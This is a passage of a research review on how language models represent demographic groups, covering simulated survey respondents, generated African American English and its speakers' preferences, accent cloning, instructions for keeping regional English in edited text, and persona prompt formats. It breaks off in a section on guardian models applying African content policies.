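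The survey of Baltimore residents in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* also suggests that models predict the direction of racial differences better than their size. GPT-4.1 correctly predicted whether Black or White residents would give higher answers on 86% of the questions. But when the researchers ranked the questions by the size of the gap, ignoring its direction, the predicted ranking had almost no correlation with the real one (−0.05).

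*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) compared simulated mental-health patients who differed only in race. The models made patients in general too ill but reproduced almost none of the racial differences found in the real population. White and Asian people's average severity scores, for example, differ by 0.755 points in the real population, and no model reproduced that gap. The evidence that models exaggerate racial differences is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they exaggerate political ones.

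### A model that hardly reacts to identity

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found that changing a simulated person's whole identity barely changed the answers given by Mistral-7B, a small open model. Each prompt gave two facts about a respondent, such as race and political party, with 169 combinations in all. The real answers again came from the American Trends Panel.

Robbani measured error by how far the model's probabilities would have to move along the answer scale to match a group's real answers. The average error was about 0.37. Answers the model gave in the role of group B were only about 0.004 closer to B's real answers than those it gave in the role of group A, a difference of under 2% of the error. In one example, the real answers of people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 points, but changing the persona moved the prediction by 1.7 points.

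This test could miss an overreaction. If the answers for A fall short of B's real position by as much as the answers for B overshoot it, the swap brings no improvement even though the answers moved a lot. But the movement itself, measured separately, was also small, averaging 3.2% of the error in the original model and 3.9% in a version with post-training.

| Identities in the prompt | Original model | With post-training |
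|---|---|---|
| Race and political ideology | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| Race and party | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Age and party | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| Religion and party | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| Race and religion | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| Education and income | 1.0% | 2.4% |

The pair with the largest effect includes race, but the table doesn't isolate the effect of race because a swap could change either fact in the pair or both. Race combined with religion had little effect, so ideology probably accounts for most of the change in the top row.

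A different test, which looked inside the model, found the weakest match for race. Robbani compared the distances between real groups' answers with the distances between the model's internal representations of those groups. In the parts of the model where the two matched best, their correlation was about 0.6 for age and party, but only 0.2 to 0.3 for race and religion. The model had therefore learned something about how groups differ, but more about age and party than about race and religion.

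The model's answers reflected little of this information. A simple predictor trained on the model's internal numbers came 21 to 31% closer to the survey than the model's own answers. But most of that improvement came from predicting how people in general answer each question. Averaging other groups' real answers to the same question, while ignoring the group itself, was even more accurate than the predictor.

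### Model, prompt or measure

Mistral-7B is smaller than most of the models that Chen and colleagues tested, and their smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, usually had the lowest index. But size doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B is about as small as Robbani's model and still exaggerated group differences. Rennard and Xypolopoulos also tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B without post-training. Its answers for different values of an identity, such as different religions, differed by 19 to 23% on average, compared with 7 to 15% for real groups. Some of that is noise, since GPT-4o-mini's answers differed by 12% when the researchers repeated the same prompt. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that small models ignore identity.

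The prompts differed more. Robbani gave the model two facts and read its answer from the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and so on, which often don't match what a model writes in full. Chen and colleagues gave seven facts about each American and told the model to predict the person's answer "based only on this profile". That instruction encourages the model to give the most common answer for each profile, a form of what Li and colleagues call accuracy optimisation. The lookup table does the same, so its stereotyping index might also be high, but Chen and colleagues don't report it. The instruction can't explain all of the stereotyping, because the index was also positive when the prompt asked for probabilities.

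How the prompt conveys race may also matter. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared six ways of telling a model who its user is. In one comparison of Asian and Black users, the model's average judgement differed about twice as much when the user's message stated their race as it did with any other cue, such as a name or chat history.

Some of the conflict comes from the units. Robbani divides movement by error, so a model with larger errors seems less responsive. The post-trained version had an average error of 0.66, against 0.37 for the original, so its 3.9% represents roughly twice as much movement as the original's 3.2%.

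Other studies divide the gap between groups by the spread of answers. In the Baltimore survey, the researchers divided each predicted gap by the standard deviation of the model's answers, and each real gap by the standard deviation of people's answers. The average variance was 0.06 in the simulation and 0.10 among people, so the same raw gap would look about 29% larger in the simulation.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, avoided this by measuring both gaps in human standard deviations. They had 37 models answer a workplace questionnaire as Lithuanian employees, then changed one fact about each employee. Changing an employee's role at work moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. Changing education moved them by 0.33, less than the real 0.44. The study didn't test ethnicity, but it shows that a model can get the size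 of a group difference about right. The researchers also found that the choice of measure can change which identity seems to matter most.

However, the difference in units alone can't explain why Robbani's results conflict with those of Chen and colleagues. In Robbani's age example, the model's answers shifted by only 15% of the real gap, which is too little whatever the unit. The difference in prompts is a more plausible explanation, but neither study tested the other's prompt on its own models.

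### One identity at a time

People have several identities at once, and Rennard and Xypolopoulos used models' errors to test whether they take into account every identity given in a prompt. Suppose a model makes one pattern of errors when it answers as a Black American and another when it answers as a Republican. If it uses both identities when it answers as a Black Republican, its errors should resemble the two patterns added together. If it uses only one, its errors should resemble the pattern for that identity alone.

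A single pattern fitted better in 75 to 82% of cases, depending on the model. These figures need a baseline, because random noise favours the single pattern, which gets two chances to fit. The researchers calculated that a single pattern would win 40.3% of the time for a version of GPT-4o-mini that combined identities perfectly, and 84.3% for one that always used only one. GPT-4o-mini's actual figure was 78.4%:

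(78.4 − 40.3)/(84.3 − 40.3) = 0.87

It was thus 87% of the way to using only one identity. When the prompt gave three facts, the sum of all three patterns fitted best in only 8 to 10% of cases, so models mostly used one or two. In real survey data, adding up the effects of two identities predicted the opinions of people with both almost as well as sampling noise allowed.

When simulating a person with two identities, the models often dropped race. They should keep whichever identity matters more in reality. By this standard, the five models with the fullest data kept race 9.5 percentage points too rarely, religion 5 points too rarely, and gender 12.5 points too often. GPT-4o-mini kept Black, Hispanic and Asian identities 19 to 22 points too rarely, but White identity 16 points too often. A simulated Black Republican may therefore speak mainly as a Republican.

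Telling GPT-4o-mini to combine both identities made no difference, and the same instruction made Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly worse. Post-training doesn't seem to be the main cause, at least in Llama 3.1 8B, where the shortfall for race was 10.8 points before post-training and hardly changed afterwards.

This could explain how a model can exaggerate one group difference and erase another in the same answer. Chen and colleagues' prompts gave both race and political views. If a model relies on one or two facts from a profile and politics is one of them, politics will explain too much of its answers and race too little. GPT-4o-mini gave party more weight than race 73% of the time, but it gave party less weight than age, education or income.

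### When the two faults are one

The stereotyping index can rise because the groups move apart or because the members of each group become more alike. The following patterns start from the two groups in the earlier example, whose average formality scores were 5 and 7.

| Pattern | Gap between averages | Within-group variance | Between-group variance | Share explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
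| Real speakers | 2 | 5 | 1 | 17% |
| Members more alike | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Members more alike, narrower gap | 1.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Wider gap only | 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Identity ignored | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0% |

In the second row, only the variation within the groups has shrunk, yet the index is 0.33, the same as when only the gap between groups has grown. In the third row, the groups have moved closer together and the index is still positive. Models could therefore pull every country towards a Western default, as the study of value personas reports, and still have a positive stereotyping index by country, because differences within each country would have shrunk even more than differences between countries.

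Li and colleagues found that models overestimate how common a group's main opinion is. This error can both exaggerate the differences between groups and understate the differences within them. Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another, equally large group would answer yes to a question. Group membership then explains 4% of the variation in answers. A model that always gives each group's most common answer would have everyone in the first group say yes and everyone in the second say no. The gap would grow from 20 points to 100, and group membership would explain all of the variation.

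But if 60% of one group and 80% of the other would say yes, the same tendency makes both simulated groups answer yes unanimously, and the real 20-point gap disappears. In an extreme case from the Baltimore simulation, every simulated respondent answered "Never" when asked how often they cycled, so there was no variation for race or anything else to explain. A model can therefore exaggerate group differences on questions where the groups' majorities disagree and erase them where the majorities agree. Averages over many questions will depend on the mix of questions the researchers chose.

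### Where the findings still conflict

This arithmetic can't resolve every conflict. Li and colleagues and the Baltimore researchers found too little variation within groups, but Rennard and Xypolopoulos found too much. GPT-4o-mini's answers were more spread out than real people's whether the prompt gave one, two or three identities, even after the researchers removed refusals. They call this "a hedge, not a caricature". The model's racial differences were also about the right size on average, so race probably explained less of the variation in its answers than in people's, the reverse of what the stereotyping index measures.

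The format of the request may be responsible. Asking a model to divide 1,000 imaginary people among the options encourages it to spread them out, whereas asking for one person's answer encourages it to give the most typical one. Chen and colleagues' study and Rennard and Xypolopoulos's both include Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, but the spread within groups can't be compared directly for either model because Rennard and Xypolopoulos report it only for GPT-4o-mini.

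## Models writing and speaking African American English, and what its speakers want

A developer who wants to correct a model that flattens or exaggerates groups has to decide how it should sound instead. It could use a group's own language variety, but it might do so badly, and members of the group might not want a machine to use it even if it did so well. The best evidence on both points is for African American English (AAE), because researchers have compared generated AAE with real AAE and have asked its speakers when they would want a model to use it.

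### What a model has to get right

AAE has many features besides habitual "be" that standard English lacks. The AAE examples below come from *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026).

| Feature | AAE | Standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Null copula (no "is" or "are") | Your mama a weight-lifter. | Your mama is a weight-lifter. |
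| Negative concord | I don't never have no problems. | I never have any problems. |
| Multiple modals | We might can go up there next Saturday. | Perhaps we can go there next Saturday. |
| Perfective "done" | I done lost my wallet. | I've lost my wallet. |

Each feature has rules, and speakers notice at once when an outsider guesses them wrong. "He be at the store right now" is wrong, for example, because habitual "be" describes what usually happens, not where someone is at the moment. Habitual "be" is also uncommon. It appears in fewer than one sentence in 200 even in tweets that researchers selected as likely AAE, so a text that uses it in every line sounds like an impression. Such mistakes can also offend, because people who aren't Black often imitate AAE on social media to make fun of it.

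### What Black readers thought of generated AAE

Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, had three models continue passages from interviews with Black Americans and from AAE tweets. They asked 228 Black Americans to rate the continuations and the original speakers' and writers' own words, without knowing which were which. The scores below run from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

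| Source of continuation | Interviews: sounds like a Black American | Interviews: mocking | Tweets: sounds like a Black American | Tweets: mocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.39 | −0.88 | −0.30 | −0.79 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.01 | −0.57 | 0.79 | −0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.85 | −0.46 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Mixtral | 0.85 | −0.74 | 0.37 | −0.20 |

The raters found the generated interviews at least as authentic as the transcribed ones and, on average, not mocking. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the models to do poorly. But the raters found Llama's tweets slightly mocking, and significantly more so than real tweets.

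The human texts were an undemanding standard, however. Raters tended to disagree that the real tweets sounded like something a Black American would say, and the interview transcripts contained marks for things like laughter, which may have made them awkward to read. Every model scored worse than people on mockery for both kinds of text. Most of those differences were not statistically significant, but with about 120 ratings per score, that doesn't show that models and people were equal.

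Each prompt gave the models two to five real examples of AAE. When the researchers left these out, the models ignored the instruction, refused, or wrote something that didn't fit the conversation. Someone who asks a chatbot for AAE without giving examples may therefore get worse results. Even with the examples, some outputs caused offence. One rater strongly agreed that a Mixtral passage full of spellings such as "dat", "tuh" and "ah" sounded like someone making fun of Black speech.

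### What a count of features found

Dunlap and McCoy compared GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 with people, using programs to detect seven features of AAE. The human texts were 272 transcribed interviews and about 110,000 tweets from 2013. Five of the features appeared in the tweets at the following rates per 10,000 sentences.

| Feature | People | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
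| Habitual "be" | 44 | 88 | 4 | 36 |
| "Ain't" | 242 | 116 | 881 | 202 |
| Perfective "done" | 14 | 3 | 66 | 13 |
| Negative concord | 250 | 205 | 267 | 72 |
| Null copula | 255 | 255 | 254 | 98 |

The paper concludes that models usually underuse AAE features, but in the tweets the pattern varied by model. Compared with people, GPT-4o mini used habitual "be" twice as often. Llama used it only a tenth as often as people did, but used "ain't" and "done" several times as often.

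Underuse was more general in the interviews, where Dunlap and McCoy had the models tell a life story. But the interview prompt, as printed in the paper, was to speak as an African American from a particular city, with no mention of AAE. Many Black Americans don't speak AAE, or don't speak it to an interviewer, so answering in standard English was consistent with the prompt. The human figures are also uncertain. The rate of "ain't" in the interviews is under one per 100 sentences in the paper's main count but over two per 100 words in a check on smaller samples, and these can't both be right. The detectors' accuracy of 96% or more is less reassuring than it sounds, because so few sentences contain habitual "be" that a program that never detected it would be over 99% accurate.

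The researchers also read ten generated interviews from each model. They found absent fathers, poverty, gangs, and escape from the neighbourhood through basketball or the army, often described in repeated phrases. They also found pride in Black history and characters who mentored younger people. The tone was upbeat. On an automatic sentiment scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4o mini's sentences averaged 0.26 and real people's averaged 0.14, though the other two models scored close to people. GPT-3.5's stories about Black Americans had the same mix of hardship and uplift. The study has no count of how often the real interviewees talked about poverty or violence, so it can't show how far the models exaggerated.

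### How both results can be true

Habitual "be" is so rare in tweets, whether by people or Llama, that a reader will almost never see it in a single one. Only a count over thousands of sentences can show that Llama underuses it. Overuse is easier to notice. Llama used "ain't" in about one sentence in 11, and people in about one in 41. Sandoval and colleagues' raters found only Llama's tweets mocking. The two studies used different sizes of Llama 3 and different prompts, so the link between overuse and mockery may be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that too much dialect offends more than too little.

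The same applies to subject matter. One story about a boy who escapes a rough neighbourhood through basketball could be true, and it becomes a stereotype only when a model produces it repeatedly. The models in the rating study also had less opportunity to stereotype, because they were continuing a real person's account rather than inventing a life.

All these models are well behind current ones, which may imitate AAE better. Better imitation would not show whether AAE speakers want models to use it.

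### When speakers want it

Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans which English they wanted a system to use in several situations. The options were always standard English, always African American English (AAE), automatic matching of the user's own language, a setting to switch between the two, or no preference. The most popular answers were standard English and the switch. Standard English was most popular in formal settings and was preferred for completing emails. People were more open to AAE in casual settings, and more willing to have the system match their language automatically in text messages. Most respondents had been to college, and about half came from the South, so they may not represent Black Americans as a whole.

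In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025) observed what people did, which is useful because surveys about imagined products can mislead. They recruited 498 Black Americans who use AAE. Each watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. A simulated assistant offered help in standard English for one video and in AAE for the other. Participants saw only phrases such as "I'd be happy to help" and "I would say it's", with the answer hidden, and chose whether to use the assistant's response or work the answer out themselves. GPT-4 had translated the phrases into AAE, and the researchers kept only those that at least four of five checkers recognised as AAE.

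The 399 participants who noticed that one assistant was using AAE relied slightly more on the one that used standard English, by 0.12 standard deviations. They also trusted it more, found it more satisfying and found it less frustrating, by about 0.2 standard deviations each, and their preference for it was clearer, at 0.44. The AAE assistant did not give participants a stronger sense of connection, which is the main benefit designers hope for.

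Their comments explain some of this. Many said the standard assistant was easier to understand or more professional. Some liked the AAE assistant, and one person said its answers "felt more like me talking". Others said it sounded like a joke, or that it didn't know "proper English". One disliked the idea of an AI using such language, especially if the programmer wasn't Black.

Sandoval and colleagues' respondents also tended to want standard English for tasks like a factual quiz, so the two studies agree more than they conflict. Neither result can be generalised to other groups. Basoah and colleagues ran the same experiment with 487 speakers of queer slang, who had no overall preference but felt more connected to the assistant that used their slang. The researchers suggest that the two groups differ because people often learn AAE from their families as children but usually pick up queer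 slang later.

### Changing the voice and keeping the words

*Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) separated dialect from accent. The researchers took 100 conversations in which a chatbot played a role such as teacher, doctor or shop assistant. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 then rewrote the chatbot's lines at three strengths of AAE, the strongest of which was meant to be hard for anyone unfamiliar with AAE to follow. For the spoken chatbots, the researchers used Claude's rewrites and a speech program that imitated a Black woman's voice from a short clip in a collection of recorded interviews. The raters were students who had grown up with AAE and often used it. Twelve rated the text and eight rated the speech.

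In text, the original standard English scored best on every measure, with especially large leads on trust and suitability for the role. The strongest AAE scored worst, and it contained more than three respellings per turn to suggest pronunciation, which the researchers say made it seem exaggerated and offensive. The prompt asked for the speech of a middle-aged woman, but raters remarked that most of the models sounded like young men.

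The models also changed more than the dialect. When a caller asks a motel to look for her husband's booking, the original chatbot says "Let me check." One rewrite changed this to "Baby girl, lemme run through these bookings one mo' time." The prompt had told the model to keep the content the same and to avoid terms as informal as "baby". Raters who disliked such lines may have objected to the familiarity, which a Black receptionist would probably also avoid with a stranger.

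In speech, the Black voice with standard wording did best. Raters preferred it to a standard voice saying the same words and found it more like themselves, though slightly less clear. This combination is familiar, since many Black Americans speak standard English with a recognisably Black accent. A little AAE in the wording also made the chatbot seem warmer than the standard one, but strong AAE again did badly.

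This is a promising result from a very small study. Finch and colleagues used one Black voice and one standard voice, so the raters may have preferred the particular speaker rather than her accent. The rating screen also labelled the chatbots "AAVE" (another name for AAE) and "Original", so raters could tell what the study was about.

### Accents in synthetic voices

Commercial synthetic voices often don't have the accent they are labelled with. In *It's not a representation of me*, Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025) tested two services, Speechify and ElevenLabs. They asked 250 people to identify the accents of ready-made voices, without telling them that each voice was supposed to share their own accent. The percentages who agreed with the service's label were as follows.

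| Label | Speechify | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|
| American | 98% | 100% |
| British | 90% | 82% |
| Australian | 81% | 0% |
| African | 78% | 10% |
| Indian | 67% | 12% |

Listeners mostly heard the mislabelled voices as American or British. Yet ElevenLabs scored higher than Speechify on a standard measure of voice quality, and neither service's "African" or "Indian" voices scored significantly worse than its American ones. A company that monitored only quality would not discover that its voices lacked the accents on their labels.

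ElevenLabs did better at cloning, or imitating a particular person's voice from a recording. Another 250 listeners rated its accuracy in reproducing accents at 78.5%, against 69% for Speechify. Michel and colleagues also played 26 people clones of their own voices. Eight said that Speechify had neutralised their accent, and six said that ElevenLabs had exaggerated it. Two people reported both problems. An Indian participant said that the only Indian accent a voice assistant offered sometimes felt "like mockery", and used the default voice instead. But a few participants liked a clone with a weaker accent and would consider using it for presentations.

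The interviews date from 2024, and the study didn't include AAE. Newer evidence on other accents suggests that cloning still involves a trade-off between resemblance and intelligibility. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, cloned 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents, and had 67 native speakers compare the clones with the originals. Clones of accented speakers sounded less like the original speakers than clones of standard speakers did, though this difference was not reliable for ElevenLabs, one of the three services. Clones were easier to understand than the originals, and accented speakers gained the most. The study excluded listeners from the accented speakers' dialect region, who might have understood the originals perfectly well, so it shows an improvement only for outsiders.

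Some engineers remove accents deliberately. Yang and Hansen (2026), in *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech*, record how a speech model's internal activity differs between accented and native speech, then use that difference to remove the accent while keeping the rest of the voice. Whether this serves speakers or erases part of how they speak depends largely on whether they asked for it.

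### Should a model imitate a group at all?

Supporters of defaulting to standard English can say that AAE speakers themselves mostly chose it for formal tasks and trusted it more in an experiment. A chatbot that never attempts AAE also can't get it wrong. And the default need not exclude anyone, since a model can reply in standard English while understanding AAE and leaving the user's own AAE uncorrected.

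Critics reply that standard English is one group's variety too, and that people expect it from computers because computers have always used it. Basoah and colleagues suggest that this expectation shaped their results, as do Finch and colleagues. If so, preferences might change once people got used to good AAE from machines, but nobody has tested this. The comment about "proper English" is harder to interpret, because it may repeat a prejudice that the speaker has heard all their life. Following such preferences helps to keep the prejudice going, but overriding them is hardly more respectful, because it tells Black users that they are mistaken about their own language.

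The case for neutrality is weaker in speech than in text, because text can leave out most signs of who is talking, while a voice always has some accent. Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* that any system that generates speech therefore makes a social judgement about the speaker. This matters most to people who speak through a device because of a disability, who may have to settle for the least unsuitable voice available.

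Better technology would answer only one of the two kinds of objection to chatbots imitating AAE. If the imitation offends because it is clumsy, a more accurate model would solve the problem. But Basoah and colleagues argue that using a group's variety can amount to claiming to belong to the group, which a machine can't honestly do. On that view, a perfect imitation is no better than a clumsy one, and may be worse. Dunlap and McCoy add that companies could profit from Black speech without crediting or paying the people it came from. Sandoval and colleagues argue instead that the gains in representation and quality of service outweigh the risks if developers guard against mocking output. Participants' comments include both kinds of objection, but no study has measured how many people would still object to AAE that they couldn't tell from a person's.

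The objection about belonging is weaker when a model is helping someone write than when a chatbot greets a stranger in AAE. If a Black user accepts an AAE suggestion in a text message, the words are the user's own and imply nothing about the model's identity. This may be why respondents were more open to automatic matching when the model was helping them write.

Ownership is another way to decide who may speak for a group. Teleki and colleagues point to Masakhane, a community that develops AI by and for Africans, and to Te Hiku Media's speech recognition by and for Māori people. Such projects address the complaint that outsiders profit from a group's language, but they don't remove disagreement within the group. AAE varies enough by region and age that even a model built by Black Americans would have to favour some speakers' usage over others'.

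Letting each user choose avoids much of this, and it was among the most popular answers in Sandoval and colleagues' survey. But users can choose only from the options offered, as the participant with a single Indian accent to choose from found. The developer also still has to set a default for everyone who never opens the settings. A system could instead match each user's language automatically, but earlier research that Sandoval and colleagues review found that AAE speakers often change how they talk so that language technology will understand them. The system would then detect standard English and reply in it, whatever those speakers would have preferred.

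## The case that rules and instructions can restore variation

Optimists see flattening as a default that a developer can change with a one-sentence instruction. A model that turns "kindly" into "please" has learned from plenty of Indian English and can write it, but when a user asks for professional prose, it produces the most common kind. Telling it to keep regional expressions requires no retraining, and if the company includes this in the model's standing instructions, it also applies to people who never open the settings. Some evidence supports this view. GPT-4o's writing suggestions switched from Western to Indian examples once a text had an Indian context, and asking models to avoid clichés made their metaphors more varied.

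Prohibitions can't supply missing variation, which is a serious problem when a model invents a character or a survey respondent. This matters much less when a model edits someone's writing, because the writer has already supplied the variation and the rule only has to stop the model from removing it. Rules should therefore work best for editing.

### An instruction to keep regional English

Navneet and colleagues tested such an instruction on 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles. Of these, 601 were in Indian English, 261 in Singaporean English and 89 in Nigerian English, with 539 in American English for comparison. A program searched the texts for the 108 markers on the researchers' list, matching whole words and phrases.

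Five small open models then rewrote every text under each of three instructions, producing 22,350 outputs. The "professional" instruction was to make the text more professional and grammatically correct. The "neutral" instruction was to improve its clarity and grammar. The "preservation" instruction added that the model should keep the text's "cultural voice & regional expressions".

The researchers measured the loss with what they call the Identity Erasure Rate:

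Identity Erasure Rate = (markers in the original − markers in the output) / markers in the original

"Kindly do the needful & revert back" contains three markers. If the model keeps only "revert back", the rate is (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67. A rate of 0 means every marker survived, and 1 means none did.

The average erasure rate over all the outputs was 10.26%, which seems to understate how often the models removed markers. The texts contained only 624 markers between them, so most had none. The paper defines the rate only for texts with at least one marker, yet the sample sizes behind its averages include every text, even the American ones, so texts without markers seem to have counted as zero erasure. When the researchers counted markers instead of texts, they found that the models had removed more than half of them under the professional instruction.

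| Type of marker | Example of a change | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | "Respected sir" to "Hello" | 71.5% |
| Syntactic | "Discuss about" to "Discuss" | 56.3% |
| Lexical | "Do the needful" to "Take necessary action" | 37.1% |
| All | | 53.1% |

The 53.1% figure better shows what happens to writers who use these expressions. The average for the professional instruction was 11.6% per text, and both figures can be right if about 22% of the texts contained a marker. Some of the paper's other figures are inconsistent. It says the researchers selected only texts with at least one marker, which is impossible because the 951 non-American texts contained only 624 markers. The averages for the three instructions also give an overall figure of 9.7%, not the reported 10.26%.

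Under the professional instruction, the average rate of marker erasure varied widely between models; it was 3.5% for Qwen3-8B and 20.5% for Mistral-7B. Navneet and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 did better because its post-training included more varieties of English. However, its rewrites were the furthest from the originals in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.589, against 0.857 for Mistral. Across all five models, the fewer markers a model erased, the less its output resembled the original.

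This makes it hard to accept the paper's conclusion that the trade-off between identity and clarity is "a myth". The researchers base that conclusion on individual outputs, where erasure and similarity were almost unrelated. But a model that strays from the text and happens to keep "kindly" hasn't served the writer well. The program may also have counted some markers as preserved when they weren't. Qwen3 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and if the program searched that reasoning too, it would have found the original markers quoted there.

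### How much the instruction achieved

The preservation instruction reduced the average erasure rate by 29% compared with the professional one, and similarity to the original rose slightly.

| Instruction | Average erasure per text | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | 11.6% | 0.742 |
| Neutral | 9.3% | 0.750 |
| Preservation | 8.2% | 0.755 |

The neutral instruction, which doesn't mention culture, produced two thirds of that improvement. The word "professional" apparently caused much of the erasure by leading the models to remove phrases like "kindly" and "do the needful". Adding the rule about regional expressions to the neutral request reduced erasure by only a further 12%. This partly supports the optimists, since it shows that wording matters and is free to change. But it also suggests that a company could achieve more by changing the instruction behind its "improve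 my writing" button than by adding a rule about culture.

The rule also did not prevent most of the loss. If the loss per marker fell in the same proportion as the average loss per text, the models still removed about 38% of the markers when told to preserve them.

Navneet and colleagues tried two stricter methods as well. In one, they tagged the markers in 200 texts and constrained the model to copy them, which reduced erasure by 47%. This is closer to a rule in the strict sense, because a program enforces it. In the other, a model wrote five versions of each text and a program picked the one with the highest score:

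score = similarity in meaning − 0.3 × erasure rate

A version with a similarity of 0.85 that lost two of three markers would score 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65. One with a similarity of 0.80 that kept all three would score 0.80 and rank higher. This method reduced erasure by 31%, hardly more than the written instruction did, and required five times as much text. Both methods directly target the quantity the researchers measured, so some improvement was almost guaranteed.

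### Is a kept marker a kept voice?

A word can survive an edit but lose its function. For example, the deference in "kindly" may read as ordinary politeness if the model has made the rest of the email brisk and informal. Navneet and colleagues call this false preservation. In Mistral's output, it rose from 8% under the professional instruction to 23% under the preservation instruction, while outright removal fell by 19%. If these figures are percentage points of the same total, most of the markers that escaped deletion because of the preservation instruction survived in form only.

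That finding is uncertain. In the paper's example of false preservation, the words are the same before and after, so only someone who knows the variety could judge whether "kindly" still conveys deference in its new surroundings. No speakers of Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English judged the outputs. The researchers used another language model to label whether outputs preserved the markers, so for now the 29% measures only whether the words survived. They plan a study with native speakers.

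Counting markers could also reward caricature. Suppose a Singaporean writes "lah" once and the model's version uses it three times. The formula gives an erasure rate of (1 − 3)/1 = −2, a better score than the model would get for keeping the single "lah", although the paper gives 0 as the lowest possible value. Even if the program treats extra markers as zero erasure, it doesn't penalise them.

The effect could be worse for a group than for one text. Suppose four Indian colleagues use 1, 2, 3 and 6 markers in their emails, and a model rewrites each email to contain 6. No marker has disappeared, so the erasure rate shows no loss. But the variance in marker counts has fallen from 3.5 to 0, and all four now sound like the colleague with the strongest regional style. Black readers disliked this kind of excess in chatbots that used heavy African American English. A fairer measure would penalise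 added markers as well as lost ones, and include speakers' judgements of whether the result still sounds like the person who wrote it.

The danger is small when a program only copies the writer's own words, but it grows when a developer trains a model to score well on the measure, because the model can raise its score easily by scattering "kindly" through every email.

### Changing how a prompt signals identity

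When a model writes as a member of a group, it has no original text to preserve, so an instruction has to draw the variation out of the model itself. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* tested whether the form of a persona prompt affects how much variation appears. It reviewed 47 earlier studies and found that their prompts differed in format and in how they signalled identity. Some prompts assign the role directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), some ask the model to think of such a person, and some begin with a short interview in which the person states their identity. To signal identity, a prompt can name the group in ordinary words, list it under labelled categories such as race and gender, or use only a title and surname, such as "Ms. Hernandez".

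The researchers combined the three formats with the three signals and had five open models write as members of 15 groups defined by race and gender. To measure stereotyping, they counted marked words, which appear significantly more often for one group than for a reference group (White people for race, men for gender). When the models described themselves as Black women, for example, they used "strength", "resilience" and "ancestors".

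Surnames and the interview format produced the fewest marked words in all five models and narrowed the gaps between groups. Using surnames instead of naming the group reduced the standard deviation of marked-word counts across groups by 3.2 to 11.4 words, depending on the model. Using the interview format instead of assigning the role directly reduced it by 2.6 to 10 words.

Sometimes the format made a large difference. When the researchers asked OLMo-2-32B to think of a Hispanic person, described in ordinary words, 98.8% of its self-descriptions were not in English, compared with none in the interview format. But Llama 3.1 8B switched language more often in the interview format than when assigned the role directly (12.6% against 8.3%), so no format is best for every model and every fault.

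Using fewer marked words does not necessarily mean more variation. The researchers argue that race or gender alone shouldn't determine how people describe themselves, so they treat any difference in wording between groups as a possible fault. By that standard, a model that ignored identity and wrote the same bland paragraph for everyone would do well. So they also measured how much the self-descriptions within each group differed in meaning. Surnames and interviews mostly increased this diversity too, but not in Llama 3.3 70B or Gemma 3 27B, two of the largest models. The researchers had no human self-descriptions to show how much diversity would be right.

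The study does have a human baseline for opinions. The models answered 100 questions from US surveys, and the researchers measured how far each model's spread of answers was from the real group's. When the prompt named the group, the average distance for the most accurate model, OLMo-2-7B, was 0.14 with a directly assigned role and 0.12 in the interview format. Random answers scored 0.25. Surnames reduced stereotyped wording, but the distance with them was 0.14 in every format, so they did not make the model's opinions more like the group's.

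One possible reason is that a surname is a weak signal of ethnicity. The models sometimes took surnames common among Black Americans to be French, and one turned "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" into a history enthusiast from Paris. If a prompt reduces stereotyping only because the model makes a Black American character French, it hasn't improved how Black Americans are represented.

Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B did worse than random answers on the survey. Llama was good at identifying a group's majority view but gave almost no weight to disagreement within the group, assigning a probability above 0.999 to a single option in 88% of cases. The study doesn't suggest that a better prompt can easily fix this.

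### Policies for African languages

Guardian models that read a written policy are another way to apply local rules. A company could give the model one policy for Ghana and another for Kenya, instead of holding both countries to American norms. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well guardian models apply such policies.

The test began with questions written for an earlier Google-led project by 155 experts in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda, including health workers, teachers, religious leaders and lawyers. One question was about a belief among young Nigerian smokers that youth protects them from the health risks. GPT-5, not the experts, wrote the policies. It received each question's topic and country and produced five to eight rules. It was prompted to make the rules culturally relevant to African contexts and to begin each with a word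 such as "If", "Always" or "Never".

Two other models then wrote conversations in which a chatbot either followed the rules or broke at least one. The researchers used Google Translate to translate the policies and conversations into African languages and kept ten of them, including Hausa, Swahili and Zulu. The guards had to identify the conversations that broke the rules. The table gives the F1 scores, out of 100, for six of the 15 models.

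| Model | How it judges | All in English | African conversation, English policy | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Fixed categories | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
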